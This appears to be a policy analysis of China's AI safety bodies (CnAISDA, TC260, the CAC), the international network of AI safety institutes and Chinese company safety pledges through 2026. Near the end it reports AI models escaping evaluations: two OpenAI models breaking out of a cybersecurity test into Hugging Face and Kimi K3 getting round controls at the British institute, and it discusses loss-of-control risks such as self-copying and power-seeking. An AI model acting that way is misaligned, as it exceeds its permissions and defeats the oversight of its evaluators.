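Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, has relevant expertise. Its director, Gao Wen, has written about how people could lose control of AI, including in a 2021 paper that considers whether a system might obey only until people can no longer switch it off. The lab is also one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practise attacking and defending computer networks, which might make it good at testing whether AI can hack. But it formally collaborates with the military's National University of Defense Technology, so anything a foreign institute taught it about such tests could help the military with cyberattacks.

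The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs online censorship, so a democratic government would be reluctant to work with it. Guest and Elmgren warn that sharing technology with the CAC could contribute directly to human rights abuses. But the CAC also reviews the models that companies must register under the Interim Measures. It would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model because the model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

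TC260 may be the most important of the five recommended bodies, even though it performs only one of the three functions. Its standard specifies the tests that companies must run before the CAC reviews their models. In February 2024 TC260 published technical guidance that covered bias, privacy and political content in detail. It also told companies to pay attention to "long-term risks", such as models that deceive people, copy or improve themselves, or help make biological and chemical weapons, but set no tests for these risks. TC260 then began turning the guidance into a more authoritative national standard. The first draft, in May 2024, left out the passage on long-term risks.

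TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, discusses both weapons and loss of control, which suggests that the committee had not lost interest in these risks. But the framework is voluntary and gives few specific instructions. In 2024 TC260 was more willing to mention catastrophic risks in documents that required little of companies than in a standard that would have more authority. Foreign experts who wanted to influence Chinese testing could usefully have asked why.

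### What open sources can miss

The survey can only show what institutions had chosen to publish, so if a Chinese security agency was testing models in secret, none of the three searches would have found it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also acknowledges that drafts of two standards BAAI had worked on could not be obtained, that no results were found from an "alignment" project announced by a CAICT-led industry alliance, and that only popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub suggested OpenCompass was more widely used than FlagEval.

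The sources may also make Chinese institutions look more worried about catastrophe than they are. Concordia AI, whose publications were part of the first search, promotes AI safety in China and has worked with CAICT on collecting good practices for managing risks from advanced models. It is well informed but likely to pay more attention to people who share its concerns. Publications are also weak evidence of influence, because a paper by a lab's researchers shows that somebody there is interested in a danger, but not whether the lab's leaders or the government would act on it.

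### Proposals for the international network

Adan, Guest and Araujo published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shortly before the network first met in San Francisco. The paper proposed three criteria for choosing joint projects: the topic should be urgent and important for safety, it should suit the institutes' technical skills, and working together should achieve more than each institute could alone.

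The authors thought standards, information sharing and evaluations met these criteria best. On standards, they wanted the network to work out what makes a good safety framework, since companies had promised to publish these frameworks but there was little agreement on what they should contain. They argued that the network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values.

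Their advice on sharing information resembles Guest and Williams's list of safe topics for unofficial talks. Institutes can share how they were set up, what software they use and how they define an AI incident. They should be more careful with technical details of models and methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Sharing test results would help institutes that have no access to the models, but companies might then refuse to be tested.

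Adan and colleagues recommend three levels of membership. Core members, which have established institutes, would vote and lead working groups. Associates, whose work on safety is at an early stage, would join the groups and see some shared material but have no vote. Observers could include companies, universities and international organisations. Britain and the United States would sit permanently on a small secretariat, and one to three other core members would serve in rotation. Companies would attend only the working groups that needed them, and would not give the whole network early access to their models.

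This structure was partly a way to involve China. The Chinese government could become an associate, much as Britain had invited Chinese officials to some sessions at Bletchley Park but not others. If members would not accept this, they could admit individual scientists or institutions as observers, and the paper names I-AIIG, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT as candidates. This second option would still be political, because CAICT belongs to a ministry and the survey had selected all of its candidates for their links to the state.

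The network also had to avoid duplicating the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park. Guest contributed to a separate paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, on how governments should organise the summits and what they should cover.

### What has changed since 2024

When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech. This took the institute further from the broader remit that critics had wanted.

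The American body, now CAISI, has changed more. Its voluntary agreements now concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI gained the right in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. But in June, Trump's executive order gave the classified tests to the National Security Agency, as another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), explains.

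The centre may since have changed its name again. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about a test of chemical risks by the company Scale AI, called it CAISSI. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Araujo and colleagues had recommended openness to protect against undue influence from companies. They paid less attention to the possibility that the institute's own government would compromise its independence.

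The network still exists, but with a narrower purpose. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It still has its ten original members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

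Since then, the network has worked on how to test AI well. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists points on which members agree, including that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before designing it, report their methods so that others can repeat them, and check how models behave in different languages. Members had not settled how much evaluators should reveal when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

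In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued in an accompanying post for being as transparent as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and methods for defeating safeguards.

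This matches Adan and colleagues' emphasis on evaluations much better than their ideas about structure. They suggested a joint secretariat, but Britain coordinates the network, and China is still not a member. The narrower focus probably makes it easier for the United States to stay, given the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI. It also means China loses less by being outside, because Chinese evaluators can use the network's public guidance without joining. They still have no say in what it recommends, and the network has no Chinese member to explain how a platform such as FlagEval produces its scores.

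## China's AI safety association and company safety commitments

When China launched CnAISDA in February 2025, the public learned little about who ran it or what it would do. Four months later, the Carnegie Endowment published the first detailed account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. The interviews mattered because CnAISDA's founders had done much of their work quietly.

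### From Bletchley to Paris

Some Chinese scientists have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. These worries first significantly affected policy in 2021, when an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. The government's immediate concern was politically sensitive content. By 2023 it also wanted AI to help the economy recover from the COVID-19 lockdowns.

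Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. A small group of Chinese experts with contacts in government and abroad wanted China to have one too. The first public sign of this came in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to the US-based AI researcher Max Tegmark.

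A month later the party leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Some observers expected this to mean a Chinese institute, but the text did not specify which risks the system would cover. The decision listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms.

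Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AISI. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent. China made no official announcement until February 2025, when it gave the task to a group of existing organisations at the Paris AI Action Summit. Canada had already taken the same approach, as had France and India in January.

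China also had a diplomatic reason to create CnAISDA. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a bid for a role in international discussions, after the international network of institutes had initially left China out. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing came to Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but an attendee recalls in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* that the official delegation kept a low profile. Academics and a retired diplomat did most of the talking about CnAISDA.

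### What kind of body it is

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Its website was only in English, and Fu Ying introduced the association to foreign readers in the *South China Morning Post*. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. The association allowed China to join international discussions without imposing new safety requirements on its own developers.

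CnAISDA is also a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between rivals. The association uses Tsinghua University's address and telephone number, and many of its leading figures work there. One is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing. Singer and colleagues expect membership to give such people more influence, and they think this will matter more than anything the association does in its own name.

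CnAISDA's relationship to the government was less clear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not identify the department responsible. Singer and colleagues suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. They were probably right. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), a follow-up for the online magazine AI Frontiers, reported that an official from the commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing.

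Despite its backing, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and this had not changed by October 2025. Britain set up its AI safety institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because CnAISDA members such as Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT test models with their own staff. But CnAISDA seems to have no team that could combine their results or check their quality.

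CnAISDA also presents itself differently to different audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in Mandarin. The English version of its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds. This may only be loose translation, but outsiders could check much more easily whether anyone had set thresholds than whether anyone had given early warnings.

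### How well the 2024 survey predicted the members

The founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), according to the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG)'s *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). If Tsinghua's membership covers I-AIIG, the network includes four of the five bodies that Guest and Elmgren recommended in 2024. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to the survey saying that the survey already covered most of the members.

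This is a good result for a method based on published safety work and links to the state. The survey had also recommended I-AIIG largely because of Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who both turned out to be central to CnAISDA.

CCID's inclusion was the surprise, since it had been a minor participant in international discussions of AI policy. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent industrial development to balance the members who care most about safety. The survey looked for organisations doing relevant safety research, so it was unlikely to identify one that the government added for either reason.

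The member list also omits TC260, the fifth recommended body. TC260 sets standards for companies inside China, so its absence fits the view that CnAISDA was built for foreign relations. Foreign officials who want to discuss what Chinese companies must do at home would still find the 2024 survey more useful than CnAISDA's website.

### Can safety ideas spread without a treaty?

In 2023 Guest estimated the chances of a treaty-like agreement. The Carnegie paper describes a route that doesn't need one. Chinese scientists signed international statements and went to Bletchley, saw the institutes other governments were building, and then created a version that suited Chinese politics. Their founding document describes the work of such institutes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, close to the functions Britain had chosen for its own. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about safety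 can spread between countries when they complement national interests. They suggest that foreigners may achieve more by helping countries adopt such ideas for their own reasons than by designing formal international structures.

The best evidence for this came after the paper. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from the most advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign systems. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to some of these risks, such as strategic deception by AI and the spread of biological and chemical weapons. The lab ran its tests on Inspect, software made by the British institute. No agreement between governments had required the framework, the tests or the use of Inspect.

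Formal diplomacy still played a large part in spreading these ideas, however. Bletchley was an intergovernmental summit, and if DigiChina is right, China wanted an institute partly because other governments had formed a group without it. The ideas might have spread more slowly if there had been no group to join.

A more serious problem is that countries most readily copy measures that require little sacrifice. Sharing testing software or setting up a network without a budget does not restrict anyone. Treaties are useful for restrictions that each country would accept only if its rival did too, such as delaying a powerful model. The Carnegie argument explains how China came to use similar tests and language, but it gives little reason to expect a Chinese company to wait while an American one goes ahead.

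Singer and colleagues also doubt China's motives, writing that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", and CnAISDA's design fits this view. But Chinese leaders were also talking more about AI's dangers. In January 2025, one of the country's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, 2025). In March, the ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said AI could open "Pandora's box". In April, the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

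Singer and colleagues infer that the experts behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. That is plausible, since Yao has received a personal letter from Xi and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But access is weak evidence of influence. An interviewee told China Media Project that "we don't really know" what China's leaders understand about AI and its abilities.

### What Chinese companies have promised

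Companies' behaviour is easier to observe than leaders' motives. Chinese developers have made three sets of safety pledges.

| Pledge | Chinese signatories | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu; 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the Paris summit in February 2025 | A promise to publish safety frameworks |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | A domestic version that closely follows the Seoul text |
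| Reissue under CnAISDA, July 2025 | Several important companies missing, notably DeepSeek | Slightly more on international cooperation and preventing risks from advanced AI |

The alliance is an industry group that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides and CAICT helps to lead. Its version of the safety commitments covered far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments did. Singer and colleagues see this as a second example of an international idea being adopted in China. A company such as Tencent could make roughly the same promises alongside its Chinese competitors, in a document from a Chinese industry body.

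Despite the similar wording, companies behaved differently. Elmgren and colleagues report that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also uneven. The main Chinese framework they could identify was Shanghai AI Lab's. It is a real advance, but a state-backed research lab has less to lose from strict rules than a company that needs to sell its models.

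DeepSeek, China's most famous AI developer, did not endorse the 2025 version, which contains slightly stronger promises. Its absence could reflect an objection to the text, a lack of interest, or something else.

The lack of company frameworks matters more as developers try to automate their own research. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign at Seoul, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". A useful safety framework would explain how much of its research a company is willing to automate, and what would make the company stop.

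### The authors' forecasts

Singer and colleagues called the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. They would look at how seriously top leaders discussed the safety of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed.

The conference had mixed results. Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, but China's diplomacy was increasingly focused on spreading AI's benefits. CnAISDA held well-attended panels on subjects such as the risks of AI agents and how countries could verify an agreement. The conference also produced the reissued company pledges and Shanghai AI Lab's framework. Elmgren and colleagues concluded in October that CnAISDA had so far taken "little substantive action" and that safety remained secondary to growth. Their unenthusiastic assessment was reasonable,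 although they had never defined what would count as success, so the conference could hardly have proved them wrong.

Their expectation that regulation might follow has proved more accurate. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released an expanded safety framework with a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It describes a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which a system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). A later framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

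CnAISDA can't take much credit for this, because TC260's 2024 framework already covered loss of control five months before the association launched. Some of the same experts may have influenced both, but that would be evidence of their own standing more than of CnAISDA's.

Singer and colleagues also thought a major incident could quickly shift China's attention from innovation to risk. A test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Responding on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan treated loss of control as a real danger, but firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI and criticized America's market-led approach for giving too little weight to safety.

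In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But Chen's emphasis was on ānquán in the sense of security against a rival. The Straits Times reported that the danger he stressed in an article that month was that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

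The incidents therefore increased attention to risk without displacing innovation. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable.

### CnAISDA in 2026

CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion of evaluations, standards and cooperation at the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended the event on 18 July, including visitors from Britain and the United States. Yao divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the event, described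 CnAISDA as "representing China" in its dealings with foreign institutes.

Singer and colleagues had described the same activities a year earlier. The speakers presented their own institutions' research, and the event gave foreigners a convenient way to meet them. That has some value, particularly while China is outside the international network, but it is much less than the supervision system the Third Plenum had called for.

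Beijing had meanwhile put more political weight behind another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it formally established in Shanghai two days before CnAISDA's discussion. The organisation has 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global governance, it now has a much larger organisation for that purpose, where it does not need an invitation from Western governments.

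CnAISDA's experts have had more success in changing what people in China can say about AI. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. An essay published in *Qiushi* in November under the name Qing Yuan went further, stating that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

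Carnegie's Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, that the essay does not call for slower development, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

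The rest of the essay supports the cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants red lines and monitoring to keep AI under human control, but recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay names the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization as places to cooperate, and does not mention CnAISDA.
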